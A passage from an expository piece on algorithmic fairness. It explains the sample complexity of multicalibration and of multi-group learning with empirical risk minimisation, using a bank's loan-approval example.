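Shabat and colleagues' earlier result concerns how accurately a sample measures this error for every predictor in a class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many records a learner needs to produce one predictor with an error of at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 1/ε³ records if the number of groups may grow as some power of 1/ε. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², because a model can predict the overall repayment rate for everyone. At ε = 0.01, that is a million records for multicalibration and 10,000 for ordinary calibration.

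The number of records needed again grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so the number of groups doesn't explain the higher power. The proof of the lower bound uses about 1/ε types of applicant and a small family of overlapping groups, chosen so that a multicalibrated model must predict accurately for nearly every type. Estimating one type's repayment rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, so estimating the rates for all the types takes about 1/ε³. Older methods needed 1/ε⁴ or more. Algorithms from 2025 had already reduced this to about 1/ε³, and the new lower bound shows that no method can improve on that rate.

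If the groups stay fixed as ε shrinks, the number of records needed again grows as 1/ε², because the bank can estimate the repayment rate separately in each intersection. With ten overlapping groups, however, this takes about 1,024/ε² records. That is fewer than 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.001, so the slower growth is of little practical use to the bank.

A perfectly multicalibrated model can still lead to a large gap in acceptance rates between groups. Suppose 70% of group a and 60% of group b would repay a loan, and the model predicts 70% for everyone in group a and 60% for everyone in group b. The model is multicalibrated for both groups, but if the bank accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 65%, it accepts all of group a and none of group b.

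### Doing as well as possible for every group

Multi-group learning instead aims for a classifier whose error in every group is within ε of the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves for that group. The best rules for two overlapping groups may disagree about people who belong to both, so there may be no single rule in the class that meets this target in every group, and the learner may have to combine several.

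Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, study the case where each group has some rule in the class that makes no mistakes on it. They apply ERM to a larger class, which contains every function that agrees with some original rule on each group. Writing p for the share of the smallest group, the sample it needs is proportional to

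[(d_H + d_G) ln(1/(pε)) + ln(1/δ)] / (pε).

A group's error then falls roughly as 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of records in the group. Without the assumption of perfect rules, it falls as 1/√n_g. Earlier work had reached the 1/n_g rate for finite families of groups, and the new result extends it to infinite families.

The larger class can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally leave ERM without a learning guarantee. ERM still works here because the guarantee applies to each group separately, and within a group the larger class can produce no more patterns of predictions than the original one. But finding a suitable function in the larger class is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases is very unlikely. Ardeshir and colleagues therefore also propose reconciling the separate rules for each group, which avoids this difficulty in certain cases.

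Small groups are again a problem because of the factor 1/p. Suppose the bank has 30,000 records, uses cut-offs on a fixed credit score, and has a perfect cut-off for each of the 1,024 intersections. A theorem with these VC dimensions would limit the error to 3.5% for a group that made up a tenth of applicants, but its limit for an intersection with 29 people would be above 100%. Real repayment is too unpredictable for perfect cut-offs to exist, so the bank would have to rely on the slower rate.

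Unlike a bound on a group gap, this standard can't be met by making worse decisions about the group that fares better. It also permits large gaps. If the best available rules have an error of 5% in group a and 20% in group b, a classifier that matches both meets the standard perfectly. A bound of 0.05 on the difference in error rates would rule out that classifier, and unless the bank found better features for group b, it could meet the bound only by making more mistakes about group a.
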